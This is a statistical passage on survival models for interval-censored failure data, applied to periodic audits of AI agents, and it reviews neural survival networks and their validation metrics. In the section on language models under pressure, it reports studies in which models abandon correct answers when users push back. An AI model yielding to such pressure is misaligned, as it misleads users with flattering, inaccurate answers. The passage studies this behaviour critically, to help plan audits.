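Both approximations understate the evidence that A is the riskier system, and Breslow's understates it more. Newer software includes the approximations missing from DeepSurv's code. The Cox loss in torchsurv, a library for training survival networks, offers both and uses Efron's by default.

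Even a good correction for ties may not be enough when inspections create all of them. *Efficient estimation of grouped survival models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) simulated studies of 1,000 people in which a gene variant affected the failure time and researchers saw failures only at set times. Efron's correction and an exact one both appeared to underestimate the variant's effect when its frequency was 5% or 20%, but not when it was 50%. A likelihood based on the probability of failing within each period was unbiased at all three frequencies. This is the interval likelihood with a relative risk added. Some neural networks now use it, including the one in *Interpretable Deep Regression Models with Interval-Censored Failure Time Data* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

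### Assigning each failure a single date

The usual workaround is to treat one date in the interval as exact, either the end (the detection date) or the midpoint. The resulting error is easy to calculate when the hazard is a constant λ, audits take place every τ months, and follow-up lasts until every system has failed. The maximum likelihood estimate of λ from exact dates is then one divided by the average failure time, and the workaround replaces that average with the average recorded time.

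A system that is clean at one audit has failed by the next with probability 1 − e^(−λτ). The average number of audits up to and including the failed one is therefore 1/(1 − e^(−λτ)), and the average detection date is τ times that. In large samples, the estimated hazard is

(1 − e^(−λτ)) / τ

A midpoint is τ/2 earlier than the detection date. Subtracting τ/2 from the average and inverting gives

(2/τ) tanh(λτ/2)

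where tanh(y) = (e^y − e^(−y))/(e^y + e^(−y)). With a true hazard of 0.10 per month, the average time to failure is 10 months, and the formulas give the following results.

| Gap between audits | Date used | Average recorded time (months) | Estimated hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Detection | 11.6 | 0.086 |
| 3 months | Midpoint | 10.1 | 0.099 |
| 12 months | Detection | 17.2 | 0.058 |
| 12 months | Midpoint | 11.2 | 0.090 |

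The date an audit detects a failure is always later than the failure itself. Using the midpoint between audits instead still gives dates that are too late on average, because more systems are at risk at the start of an interval than at the end, so more failures happen in the first half. With yearly audits, the average failure occurs 4.8 months into its interval, 1.2 months before the midpoint.

Let x = λτ be the time between audits as a fraction of the average time to failure. When x is small, using detection dates as failure times lowers the estimated failure rate by a fraction of about x/2, while using midpoints lowers it by only about x²/12. To keep the error within 5%, x can be as large as 0.1 with detection dates and 0.8 with midpoints. In this example, that means auditing at least every month with detection dates or every eight months with midpoints.

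More data do not correct the error from using midpoints. With yearly audits and 100 systems, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.072 to 0.107, which includes the true value. With 1,000 systems, the interval narrows to about 0.084 to 0.095 and excludes the true value.

Using interval midpoints as failure times also distorts comparisons between groups. If web access doubles the hazard from 0.10 to 0.20 per month, midpoints from yearly audits give estimates of 0.090 and 0.139, a ratio of 1.55 instead of 2. Riskier agents tend to fail earlier in each interval, so the midpoint overstates their failure times by more. An operator should therefore base the gap between audits on the failure rate of the riskiest group rather than the average rate.

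DeepSurv uses only the order of the dates, so switching from detection dates to midpoints changes nothing when all systems share one audit schedule, but it matters when schedules differ. Suppose two groups both have a hazard of 0.10 per month, but auditors check one every 3 months and the other every 12. Detection dates give rates of 0.086 and 0.058, so the group audited more often seems to fail about 1.5 times as fast. A Cox model with Efron's correction would give a ratio of about 1.6 on the same dates and about 1.1 on midpoints. If auditors check agents with web access more often, DeepSurv could learn from detection dates that web access raises the risk of failure, even if it has no effect.

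### How the workaround has performed

The errors can be large, as simulations confirm. In *Cause-specific hazard Cox models with partly interval censoring*, Descallar, Ma and colleagues (2024) generated data with two competing kinds of failure and fitted Cox models to the midpoints. In the worst case, three quarters of the times were interval- or left-censored, and the estimate of a coefficient whose true value was 1 was off by about 0.4 on average. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 7% of the time with 200 units and never with 1,000. With a method based on the full likelihood, they contained it 93% of the time at both sample sizes.

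Descallar and colleagues then analysed a trial of aspirin in 19,114 older people, whom doctors assessed for dementia every two years. The two methods largely agreed. For example, the hazard ratio for men compared with women was 1.41 with the full likelihood and 1.34 with midpoints. They suspect that the methods agreed because 92% of the observations were right-censored. Only 3% of participants were diagnosed with dementia, so the group at risk hardly changed between assessments, and putting two failures in the wrong order barely altered the denominators in the partial likelihood.

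Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Health economic evaluation of discrete event simulation model*, also found that the choice of date made little difference. They studied flare-ups of chronic lung disease, with visits every three months and a median time to the first flare-up of 24 to 36 months. Four ways of choosing a date, including midpoints and detection dates, changed their results by less than 2%. With a constant hazard, x would be only 0.06 to 0.09, so we would expect a small difference. It was also a mild test, because they had fitted their Weibull model with the interval likelihood and needed single dates only to schedule events in a cost simulation. For first events, they recommend drawing the date from the fitted Weibull curve within the interval.

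Even when audits are close together, using the midpoint as the failure time can give the model the wrong covariates if they change between audits. Suppose an agent is audited on days 0 and 90, has web access only from day 30 to day 44, and fails on day 40 because of it. The midpoint is day 45, after web access ended, so the model attributes the failure to the configuration without web access.

Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error in *Data-driven simulations to assess the impact of study imperfections* by simulating temporary cognitive impairment in 1,250 older people who took sedatives on and off, with visits about 92 days apart. The covariate was whether a person had taken the drug in the past two weeks. When the drug truly raised the hazard, using the midpoint between visits as the event time underestimated the logarithm of the hazard ratio by 25% to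 27%, and using the detection date underestimated it by 34% to 41%. A true hazard ratio of 2.0 was estimated as about 1.7 with midpoints and 1.5 with detection dates.

Only 285 of the 1,250 people had an event in up to three years, so x was small, and using midpoints would have caused little error if the covariate had stayed fixed. For an AI agent whose tools or permissions change every few weeks, quarterly audits could therefore be too far apart for midpoints to be accurate, even if failures are rare.

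## Which neural networks can learn from intervals, and how can their predictions be checked?

The usual way to train a network on audit intervals, which DeepSurv cannot use directly, is to model the baseline hazard as well, so that the network predicts a complete survival curve S(t | x) for a system with covariates x. Training then minimises minus the logarithm of the interval likelihood:

−∑ ln[S(Lᵢ | xᵢ) − S(Rᵢ | xᵢ)]

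This loss requires neither exact dates nor an order of failures. For a system that failed between L and R, the logarithm splits into two parts:

ln[S(L) − S(R)] = −H(L) + ln(1 − exp(−[H(R) − H(L)]))

The first part rises as the network assigns less hazard before the last clean audit, and the second rises as it assigns more hazard between the two audits. For a system that never failed an audit, only −H(L) remains.

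Each predicted survival curve must start at 1 and never rise. Published networks differ mainly in how they ensure this and in which kinds of covariate effects they allow.

### Two simple designs

A Weibull network takes a system's covariates and outputs the shape k and the scale η. An exponential function at the output keeps both positive, so the Weibull formula gives a valid survival curve.

Suppose k is 0.8. For an agent that failed between months 3 and 6, lowering η from 22 to 10 months raises the predicted probability of failure in that interval from 0.11 to 0.17 and reduces the loss by 0.39. For an agent still clean at month 12, the same change lowers the predicted probability of staying clean that long from 0.54 to 0.31 and increases the loss by 0.54. If agents with web access tend to fail early, training will therefore lower η for them and raise it for the others.

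If all systems share one k, this is a proportional hazards model, because H(t | x) = t^k × η(x)^(−k). Halving η multiplies the hazard by 2^k at every age, or by 1.74 when k is 0.8. If k also depends on the covariates, the hazards of two groups can cross. But it is hard to estimate how k varies, because even quarterly audits lose much of the information about the shape, so a shared k is safer for a small dataset.

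The other simple design needs no formula for the baseline, but it works best when all systems have the same audit dates t₁, t₂ and so on. For a system that was clean at audit j − 1, the probability that audit j finds a failure is

pⱼ(x) = 1 − exp(−exp(aⱼ + g(x)))

Here g(x) is the output of a neural network, as in DeepSurv. Each audit has one parameter aⱼ, and training adjusts these parameters along with the network's weights.

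This is exactly the Cox model, seen only at the audit dates. Under proportional hazards, H(t | x) = H₀(t) exp(g(x)), where H₀ is the cumulative baseline hazard. A system that is clean at one audit fails by the next with probability

1 − S(tⱼ | x)/S(tⱼ₋₁ | x) = 1 − exp(−[H₀(tⱼ) − H₀(tⱼ₋₁)] exp(g(x)))

Setting aⱼ = log[H₀(tⱼ) − H₀(tⱼ₋₁)] gives the formula for pⱼ. The baseline hazard can have any shape between audits, because the formula uses only its total over each gap.

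Multiplying the probabilities also gives the interval likelihood, which is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)p₃ = S(t₂) − S(t₃) for a system that fails its third audit. Training is therefore ordinary yes-or-no classification, with one row for each audit of each system. The 100 systems in the earlier example provide 100 + 82 + 70 + 61 = 313 rows, of which 46 are failures. Ties need no correction. If a system misses its first audit and fails its second, the analyst uses exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) as the baseline hazard for the combined gap.

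Nnet-Survival (Gensheimer and Narasimhan, 2019) also predicts one failure probability per period. *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025) explains that the network uses the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) with a separate output z for each period, so a covariate's effect can change from one period to the next.

The choice of function matters if a covariate has a single effect across all audits. Suppose web access doubles the hazard. An 18% chance of failing within a quarter then becomes 1 − 0.82², or 33%, and the odds of failure rise 2.2-fold. If the only audit is at the end of the year, a 46% chance of failing within the year becomes 71%, and the odds rise 2.9-fold. A logistic model would give two different effects for the same doubling of the hazard, while g(x) in the Cox version rises by ln 2 under either schedule.

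A network with a separate output for each period can also memorise the training data more easily. *Understanding Overparametrization* proves that a large enough Nnet-Survival network can bring its training loss arbitrarily close to the minimum, but only if its weights grow without limit. Anyone who trains such a network therefore has to stop training early or penalise large weights.

### Smooth baselines for irregular audits

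When systems have many different audit dates, a separate parameter for every gap is impractical. Most published networks instead build H₀ from a few smooth curves.

Tao Sun and Ying Ding took an early step in 2023 with a network for predicting Alzheimer's disease. They kept proportional hazards, learned g(x) with a neural network, and described the baseline with a Bernstein polynomial. If time s runs from 0 to 1, a Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 is

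H₀(s) = φ₀(1 − s)² + 2φ₁s(1 − s) + φ₂s²

Its slope is 2(φ₁ − φ₀)(1 − s) + 2(φ₂ − φ₁)s, so the curve never falls if φ₀ ≤ φ₁ ≤ φ₂. The same rule holds for higher degrees. A drawback is that every coefficient affects the whole curve. Wu, Du and colleagues call these polynomials numerically fragile in *Efficient estimation for deep generalized accelerated hazards models with interval-censored data* (2026). They instead use splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined at chosen dates.

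Zhou, Zhang and Yu (2023), in *Partial Linear Cox Model with Deep ReLU Networks*, also used splines. Each of theirs rises from 0 to 1 and has a positive weight, so their sum cannot fall. They divided the covariates into two sets, x and z:

H(t | x, z) = H₀(t) exp(βx + g(z))

The network models the effects of the covariates in z, while each covariate in x has an ordinary coefficient with a confidence interval. An auditor could put web access in x and everything else known about the agents in z, and report a single hazard ratio for web access.

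To test the model, Zhou and colleagues simulated units with one yes-or-no covariate in x and ten covariates in z. The true β was 1.2, a hazard ratio of 3.3. Each unit had ten possible visits and, in the setting below, attended each with probability 0.4. The effect of z depended on the absolute value of a sum. Neither a linear model nor a sum of separate curves can reproduce that effect.

| Model | Bias in β, 500 units | Bias in β, 1,000 units | Coverage of 95% intervals, 500 units | Coverage, 1,000 units |
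|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Cox | −0.782 | −0.812 | 20% | 4% |
| Additive Cox (one curve per covariate) | −0.412 | −0.438 | 87% | 67% |
| Neural network | −0.052 | −0.037 | 95% | 95% |

With 500 units, the linear model's average estimate corresponds to a hazard ratio of only 1.5. More data did not help, because the model had the wrong form. The network was nearly unbiased, but its estimates varied more across simulated datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.39 compared with 0.25 for the linear model. The network's estimate from a single study of 500 units could therefore still be far from the true β.

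The network did worse in a simulation where the ten effects were separate cosine curves added together. With 1,000 units, its bias was −0.193 and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time, while the additive model had a bias of 0.029 and coverage of 95%. Zhou and colleagues describe the network's coverage as generally close to 95% in all four of their cases, which overstates its coverage in this one.

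The paper also applies the model to a survey of 5,813 older people in China, where the last visit before cognitive impairment began and the first visit after it were 5.3 years apart on average. The linear part of the model gave a hazard ratio of 0.75 for people who exercised, a kind of result that a fully neural model cannot provide directly.

### Covariate effects that change with age

Proportional hazards is a strong assumption for AI systems. Web access might be dangerous in an agent's first weeks and matter little once the operator has blocked the worst websites. Yuan and colleagues relax the assumption with a transformation G:

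H(t | x, z) = G[H₀(t) exp(βx + g(z))], where G(u) = ln(1 + ru)/r

As r approaches 0, G(u) approaches u and the model reduces to the Cox model. With r = 1, if a covariate doubles the hazard at the start, the hazard ratio falls to 1.33 by the time half of the unexposed systems have failed, and then approaches 1. A Cox model in which each system has an unrecorded frailty, drawn from a gamma distribution with variance r, gives the same formula.

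Yuan and colleagues simulated datasets of 500 units and used 320 units from each for training. When ten covariates interacted, the mean squared error of the predicted survival curve was 0.019 for their network and 0.039 for an additive spline model. When the covariates' effects were additive, the spline model was more accurate, with an error of 0.009 compared with the network's 0.016. A 2024 network by Mingyue Du and colleagues had errors of 0.034 with interactions and 0.032 without, which Yuan and colleagues attribute partly to estimated cumulative hazards that sometimes fell with time.

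They then studied 938 people with mild cognitive impairment and reported that only their method found age to be a significant risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. This finding needs caution because the network's standard errors seem too small. With r = 0, their coefficient for age was 0.092, with a standard error of 0.029, while a conventional model gave a larger coefficient of 0.123, with a standard error of 0.073. The network's standard error for gender was 0.048. The data contain only 359 diagnoses, and even with exact dates, a Cox model can hardly estimate the effect of a yes-or-no covariate from that many events with a standard error below 2/√359, or 0.11.

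The model by Wu and colleagues allows covariates to speed up time as well as to multiply the hazard:

H(t | x) = H₀(t × exp(g₁(x))) × exp(g₂(x))

This combined model could suit AI agents that differ in how heavily people use them. If an agent makes twice as many tool calls per day, its risk may build up as if time ran twice as fast, which is an effect on g₁. A dangerous tool may instead raise the risk of every call, which is an effect on g₂. The data can separate the two effects only if the baseline is not a Weibull. For a Weibull, H₀(ct) = c^k H₀(t), so speeding up time has the same effect as multiplying the hazard. Wu and colleagues also found standard gradient methods highly unstable for training the model, and developed an algorithm that updates the baseline and the covariate effects separately.

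Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ICODEN*, impose no fixed relation between the covariates and the hazard. Their network takes the time t, the covariates and the cumulative hazard so far, and outputs the hazard at that moment. The cumulative hazard is the solution of a differential equation:

dH/dt = f(H, t, x), with H(0) = 0

A computer solves the equation in small steps. If the network outputs a hazard of 0.08 per month at the start, a step of 0.1 months adds 0.008 to H. The solver then evaluates the network again at the new time and the new H, and continues through L to R. Real solvers apply the same principle with more accurate steps. The output function keeps the hazard positive, so H always rises and the model needs no splines. A version of the likelihood also covers left truncation.

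Wang and colleagues compared ICODEN with a linear Cox model for interval-censored data, training both on 1,000 simulated units and testing them on another 1,000. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted survival probabilities.

| Simulated hazards | Covariate effects | Covariates | ICODEN | Linear Cox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Linear | 20 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Proportional | Linear | 300 | 0.115 | 0.049 |
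| Proportional | Non-linear | 20 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| Proportional | Non-linear | 300 | 0.155 | 0.234 |
| Not proportional | Linear | 20 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Not proportional | Linear | 300 | 0.216 | 0.435 |
| Not proportional | Non-linear | 20 | 0.046 | 0.064 |
| Not proportional | Non-linear | 300 | 0.207 | 0.358 |

The Cox model usually predicted more accurately when hazards were proportional. Wang and colleagues write that ICODEN "consistently outperforms" the Cox models when hazards are not proportional, but with 20 covariates and linear effects the Cox model had about half of ICODEN's error. ICODEN's advantage was clearest with 300 covariates, where neither model predicted well. A squared error of 0.207 means that the predicted survival probabilities were typically off by about 0.45. Predicting 0.5 for every unit at every time would give a squared error of at most 0.25.

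The differences were smaller on real data. Wang and colleagues predicted the onset of Alzheimer's disease in 1,740 people from genetic variants and a few personal details, and measured accuracy with a Brier score, for which lower is better. With 71 variants, the fewest tested, the simpler Cox model had the best score of all, 0.054, and ICODEN scored 0.061. With 371 variants, the Cox model scored 0.065 and ICODEN 0.060. With 623 variants, the Cox software failed to run and ICODEN scored 0.068.

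ICODEN did better on a larger dataset about age-related macular degeneration, with 7,803 eyes from 4,394 people. It scored 0.107 with 89 variants and 0.101 with 1,497. A Cox model scored 0.113 with the 89 variants and 0.110 with a single genetic risk score instead. The standard deviations of these scores were between 0.004 and 0.008, so the gains are modest. An operator with a dozen covariates per agent has little reason to expect more from ICODEN than from a Cox model, unless the hazards are clearly not proportional.

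### Rare failures and small samples

Zhou and colleagues recommend their network for moderate sample sizes. They warn that training becomes unstable with a small sample, so the analyst has to restart it more often from different initial weights. In their simulations, they trained each network from five starting points and kept the version with the highest likelihood on validation data.

The number of failures can matter more than the number of systems. This is a problem for AI audits if failures are rare and some covariates take a lot of work to collect, for instance because an expert has to read each agent's instructions and permissions. *Deep learning for interval-censored failure time data from case-cohort studies* (Xiao and Long, 2025) offers a way to reduce this work. In a case-cohort study, researchers record these covariates only for a random sample of all units and for every unit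 that failed.

Suppose auditors have checked 1,800 agents, and 180 of them have failed. Experts review a random 20% of the agents and all the remaining failures. They therefore review all 180 failed agents and about 324 others, or about 504 in total. This sample over-represents failures, so each agent that did not fail gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, in the interval likelihood, and each failed agent gets a weight of 1.

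Xiao and Long simulated this situation with a network that used Bernstein polynomials for the baseline. They measured the relative error of g(x), where a model that ignores all covariates would have an error of 1. The errors below are from a Cox setting with non-linear effects.

| Training data | Approximate number of units | Approximate number of failures | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-cohort sample | 504 | 180 | 0.39 |
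| Simple random sample of the same size | 504 | 50 | 0.48 |
| Random 20% only | 360 | 36 | 0.52 |

A linear model trained on the case-cohort sample had an error of 0.42, so it did better than a network with 50 failures. The case-cohort design has less advantage over simple random sampling when failures are common. When the failure rate was 30% and the case-cohort sample included only half of the failures outside the random 20%, training on it gave an error of 0.32, compared with 0.34 for a simple random sample of the same size.

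These results suggest that a neural network may predict poorly when trained on data from a small audit programme. The 100 systems in the earlier example had 46 failures, about as many as the simple random sample in the table. With that sample, the network's error was nearly half that of a model with no covariates. A Weibull or linear Cox model with two or three well-chosen covariates is a better start for such data.

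On real data, a network can also predict no better than a linear model. Xiao and Long used a Nigerian survey of 5,730 children, of whom 663 had died. The Brier score was 0.0825 for their network and 0.0826 for a linear model, with standard deviations above 0.002. The network did describe the risks in more detail. SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the covariates, showed a higher risk for the children of both very young and older mothers, which a single linear term cannot express.

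All these applications concern human health. How well the networks would work on AI audits is unknown, and an operator would have to find out by checking their predictions on systems not used in training.

### Checking predictions without true failure times

The test systems also must not be used to choose the model's settings. Yuan and colleagues used the same 196 people to choose the settings, including r, and to measure accuracy, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is.

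The most direct check is the interval likelihood on the test systems, which Xiao and Long used to choose their settings. It uses only what the auditors saw and is scored as the average of −ln[S(L) − S(R)], where lower is better. If one network gave a probability of 0.30 to the interval in which an agent failed and another gave it 0.20, the first network's loss for that agent would be lower by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

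In the example of 100 systems, a model that assigns every system the same probabilities, equal to the overall shares for the four quarters and the clean group, has an average loss of 1.30. A network that has learned something useful from the covariates should score below this benchmark on similar test systems. With a single audit at month 12, the benchmark would be 0.69, because two outcomes are easier to predict than five. Analysts can therefore use the interval likelihood to compare models on the same audits, but not across different audit schedules.

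To see where a model goes wrong, which the interval likelihood does not show, an analyst can sort the test systems into groups by predicted risk and draw Turnbull's estimate for each group. Wang and colleagues did this and found clearly different survival curves in the groups that ICODEN had identified. As well as separating the groups, a model should predict an average curve for each group that passes close to Turnbull's estimate at the audit dates.

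Calculating the C-index, or concordance, requires knowing which system in a pair failed first. With audit data, the simplest approach is to count only pairs whose intervals do not overlap. The 100 systems form 4,950 pairs, and the order is known in 3,243 of them. Of these, 2,484 pair a failed system with a clean one. Quarterly audits also show the order in 759 of the 1,035 pairs in which both systems failed, but a single yearly audit would not show it in any of them.

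Discarding pairs of systems whose order of failure is unknown tends to leave the easy pairs, because their failures were further apart. A method by Tsouprou keeps the discarded pairs by using estimated distributions of the two failure times to work out which system probably failed first, but the result depends on those estimates. Concordance also doesn't measure the level of risk, so a model that overstates every hazard tenfold gets the same score as a correct one.

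A related measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), shows how well a model separates systems that fail by a given time from those that do not. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive Accuracy of Markers or Risk Scores for Interval Censored Survival Data*, warn that treating midpoints or detection dates as failure times biases the estimate, and that leaving out everyone whose interval contains the chosen time wastes information. They used splines to estimate the joint distribution of the risk score and the failure time. In simulations with 300 people, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true AUC between 93% and 97% of the time. With 100 people, coverage was as low as 82%. An operator who sets aside a fifth of 500 systems for testing would also have only 100.

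Wang and colleagues also report the share of units whose predicted median failure time lies outside the recorded interval. This share is easy to understand but a poor measure of how good the predictions are. Suppose failures follow a constant hazard with a median of 13.5 months, and auditors check every system each quarter until it fails. Only about 8% of failures occur in the same quarter as the median, so even a perfect model's predicted median would lie outside the recorded interval for about 92% of systems.

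When many units are right-censored, the measure instead favours models that predict late failures. In the eye study, 73% of eyes were right-censored, and any predicted median after the last visit counted as correct for them. A model that put every median beyond the end of the study would have been wrong for only 27% of eyes, while the models Wang and colleagues tested were wrong for 28% to 32%. The model with the lowest error, 28%, used no genetic data and had the worst Brier score.

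The Brier score itself has a subtler problem. At each time t, it takes the squared difference between the predicted survival probability and the truth, which is 1 if the unit has not yet failed and 0 if it has. Within an interval the truth is unknown, so both Wang and colleagues and Xiao and Long fill it in from the model's own curve:

[S(t) − S(R)] / [S(L) − S(R)]

After a last clean audit at L, this becomes S(t)/S(L), so the model's score depends partly on its own predictions. Suppose two networks both predict that 54% of agents survive to month 12, but network A predicts 30% at month 24 and network B predicts 50%. An agent passes its last audit at month 12, and no one checks it again. The value filled in for its true outcome at month 24 is 0.30/0.54 = 0.56 for A and 0.50/0.54 = 0.93 for B. The squared differences between prediction and filled-in value are 0.07 and 0.18, so A gets the better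 score for a prediction that no audit has tested. A network that predicted certain failure by month 24 would have zero error, because its filled-in value would also be 0.

Yang, Rizopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Time‐Dependent Predictive Accuracy Metrics in the Context of Interval Censoring*, instead score the prediction against both possible outcomes and weight each score by that outcome's probability under the model's curve. In the example, this gives 0.31 for A and 0.25 for B, which reverses the ranking. A prediction of certain failure would still score zero, so the model continues to influence its own score.

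The alternative is to use only the units whose outcome is certain. Zhou and colleagues score each prediction only at times outside the unit's interval, which avoids the circularity but does not test the curve inside the interval. Yang and colleagues examined a version that uses only people with a known outcome and gives them extra weight to represent those who left the study early. The choice of method can change the score greatly. For one model of prostate cancer progression, tested on 812 patients, the Brier score was 0.17 with the model's own probabilities and 0.07 with the known outcomes only.

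In simulations, where the true times were available, the self-graded Brier score had a typical error of 0.015, compared with 0.087 for the version that used only known outcomes. When checks were between 0.3 and 4 years apart, the errors were 0.023 and 0.135. The self-graded AUC was also more accurate overall, though it tended to be too high. Yang and colleagues warn that the approach can be "overly optimistic" because it relies on the model being right. The two wrong models they tested were only slightly wrong, as one left out a covariate and the other treated a curved trend as a straight line. A neural network that has overfitted a few dozen failures could be much further from the truth, and its Brier score might not show this.

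## What have survival models already found about AI failures?

Researchers have fitted survival models to failures of language models and self-driving cars, mostly using simpler methods than the networks above. Nearly all of these studies had logs of when each failure happened, so they did not have to handle unknown failure dates. Their results are still useful for planning audits because they show what shapes an AI system's hazard can take and how much an estimate depends on the choice of model.

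### Language models under pressure to change a correct answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied how long a language model keeps to a correct answer while a user argues against it. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. After a correct first answer, the model received up to eight follow-ups, such as "Are you sure?", an appeal to expert authority or a plausible wrong answer. The event was the first round in which the model abandoned its correct answer. Conversations in which the model kept its correct answer through round 8 were right-censored. The data contain 36,951 turns.

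Li and colleagues compared Cox models with accelerated failure time models, in which covariates stretch or shrink the time to failure by a constant factor. The covariates were the AI model, subject, difficulty, prompt length and several measures of drift, which is how far the text's meaning had moved from one prompt to the next or from the conversation so far.

The Weibull and basic Cox models were about equally good at ranking test conversations by how soon they would fail, with C-indexes of 0.874 and 0.861. The integrated Brier score (the Brier score averaged over the rounds) was 0.180 for the Weibull model and 0.344 for the Cox model.

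Li and colleagues attribute this large gap partly to a violation of the proportional hazards assumption. In a statistical test, the effect of drift between consecutive prompts changed during the conversation (p = 0.03). But their Weibull model also assumes proportional hazards, because all conversations share one shape k. A violation should also leave the Cox model's average prediction roughly right, because the usual baseline hazard estimate makes the predicted failures in each round equal the observed total in the training data, even if the covariate effects are wrong.

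The scores for individual rounds suggest other causes.

| Round | Basic Cox | Weibull | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.223 | 0.207 | 0.214 |
| 4 | 0.366 | 0.267 | 0.265 |
| 6 | 0.432 | 0.195 | 0.209 |
| 7 | 0.446 | 0.120 | 0.116 |
| 8 | 0.446 | 0.027 | 0.000 |

Predicting 50% for every conversation in every round scores 0.25. The Cox model did worse than that from round 3 onwards, although it ranked the conversations well. This suggests that its survival curves were poorly calibrated, and Li and colleagues call them overconfident. One possible cause is that the curves were calculated from first-round values. The model used a new drift value in each round, but drift between prompts is zero in round 1 by definition, so such curves would leave out the effect of the covariate that raised the hazard most.

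The log-normal model's score of 0.000 in round 8 looks too good. It would require correct, nearly certain predictions for every conversation, but of the 140 test conversations that Li and colleagues describe in detail, 88 failed and 52 did not. Common scoring software leaves out conversations censored exactly at the round being scored. If that happened here, a model could score close to zero in round 8 by predicting that every conversation would fail by then.

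The accelerated failure time models also received summaries of drift over the whole conversation, which can include information from rounds after the one they are predicting. Round 8 alone accounts for about a third of the gap between the Cox and Weibull models, and the last three rounds account for three quarters. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a Weibull curve describes AI failures better than a Cox model. A fair test would give both models the same information in each round.

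An abrupt change in meaning between prompts raised the hazard, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o, while drift accumulated over the conversation lowered it. The drift measure may partly reflect the type of follow-up, because the follow-ups came from eight fixed templates and the covariates did not include the template. For example, switching from "Are you sure?" to a specific wrong answer changes the meaning a lot and may also put more pressure on the model.

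Li and colleagues also turned their Weibull model into an alarm. In each round, it calculates the probability of failure within the next two rounds, 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t), and raises an alert if that probability exceeds a set threshold. It raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the failing conversations, and a false alarm in 19% of the others. About 87% of the conversations with an alert went on to fail, but this share depends on how common failures were in the test. If only 1% of conversations failed and the alarm worked equally well, about 4% of those with an alert would fail.

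### Agents that stop waiting

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow experiment, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waited or took the single marshmallow, which ended the run. Taking the marshmallow counted as the event, and runs in which the agent waited to the end were right-censored. The study covered 84,540 runs across eight model families and 64 combinations of conditions.

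The paper reports that agents stopped early in 17.6% of runs, but its count of 14,025 early endings is 16.6% of all runs. The 17.6% figure may be an unweighted average across experimental conditions of different sizes.

The shape of the hazard differed between model families:

- GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early peak, with most of the risk in the first two or three steps.
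- Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and another rise in the last six steps.

These groups are rough. For example, the paper lists Qwen3-235B with the nearly flat families in one place and with the early-peak families in another.

No single Weibull curve fits all three shapes. Across all families, 6.2% of agents took the marshmallow at the first step and 82.4% never took it. A Weibull curve through these two points has a k of about 0.37, so its hazard falls throughout the run and misses the late rise in Llama and Devstral. Fitting a separate Weibull curve to each family would improve the fit for the flat hazards and perhaps the early peaks, but not for a hazard that falls and then rises.

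Bogdanov and colleagues used a logistic regression with a separate baseline value for each step, so the baseline can follow any shape. However, all families share that baseline, and the model only shifts it up or down for each family. Separate baselines for eight families would take 160 parameters instead of 27. Their 84,540 runs are enough to estimate that many, but an operator's 100 audited systems would not be.

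The roles, or personas, that the researchers assigned to the agents had the largest effects. The odds of taking the marshmallow at a given step were 8.65 times as high for agents told to be a child as for those told to be an adult. If agents with an adult persona had a 0.2% chance of taking it at each step, or 4% over the whole run, agents with a child persona would have a 1.7% chance at each step, or 29% over the run. Requiring agents to question themselves before deciding raised the odds slightly, by 10%.

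These events may not be failures. The rules allowed agents to eat the marshmallow at any time, and an agent told that it is a child who craves sweets may be following its instructions when it eats the marshmallow. Without the personas, almost all agents waited until the end. The study is therefore better evidence of how the hazard responds to instructions than of how often agents break a commitment by themselves.

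Neither study shows how the hazard changes over weeks of deployment, because both measure time from the start of each conversation or run. Suppose a customer-service chatbot has 1,000 independent conversations a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the chatbot has not failed yet, its chance of a first failure on any given day is 9.5%, whether the hazard rises or falls within a conversation.

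*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) measures time to failure as the number of responses drawn from a model for a given prompt before an unsafe one appears. If unsafe responses have a probability of one in a million and researchers draw only ten responses per prompt, almost every prompt is right-censored. The paper's method therefore aims for a lower bound on the number of draws instead of an exact prediction.

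### Disengagements of self-driving cars

The most detailed field data on AI failures come from self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on its roads to report every disengagement. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a public repository that includes these records for Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, which together reported 479 disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019.

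A car usually goes back to testing after a disengagement, so it can have several. Waymo's 123 cars had 224 disengagements, and a study of first failures would have to discard at least 101. Models for repeated events use all 224 by estimating how often disengagements happen, whether or not the car has had one before.

The rate also has to account for exposure, here the miles driven, as in the earlier comparison of Zoox and Waymo. Pan and colleagues include the mileage in a simple model for each company:

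expected disengagements in month t = miles × exp(α + βt)

A negative β means the rate per mile is falling. Waymo's estimate was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month, or 38% between the first and last months of the study.

The uncertainty depends on how much the monthly counts vary around this trend. The model starts from a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Waymo averaged 9.3 disengagements a month, so a typical month should differ from the trend by about 3. The actual variance was 2.03 times the Poisson value. This can happen when a software fault or a difficult new route causes several disengagements in the same month. Because of this extra variance, Waymo's 224 disengagements provide about as much information on the trend as 110 independent ones would.

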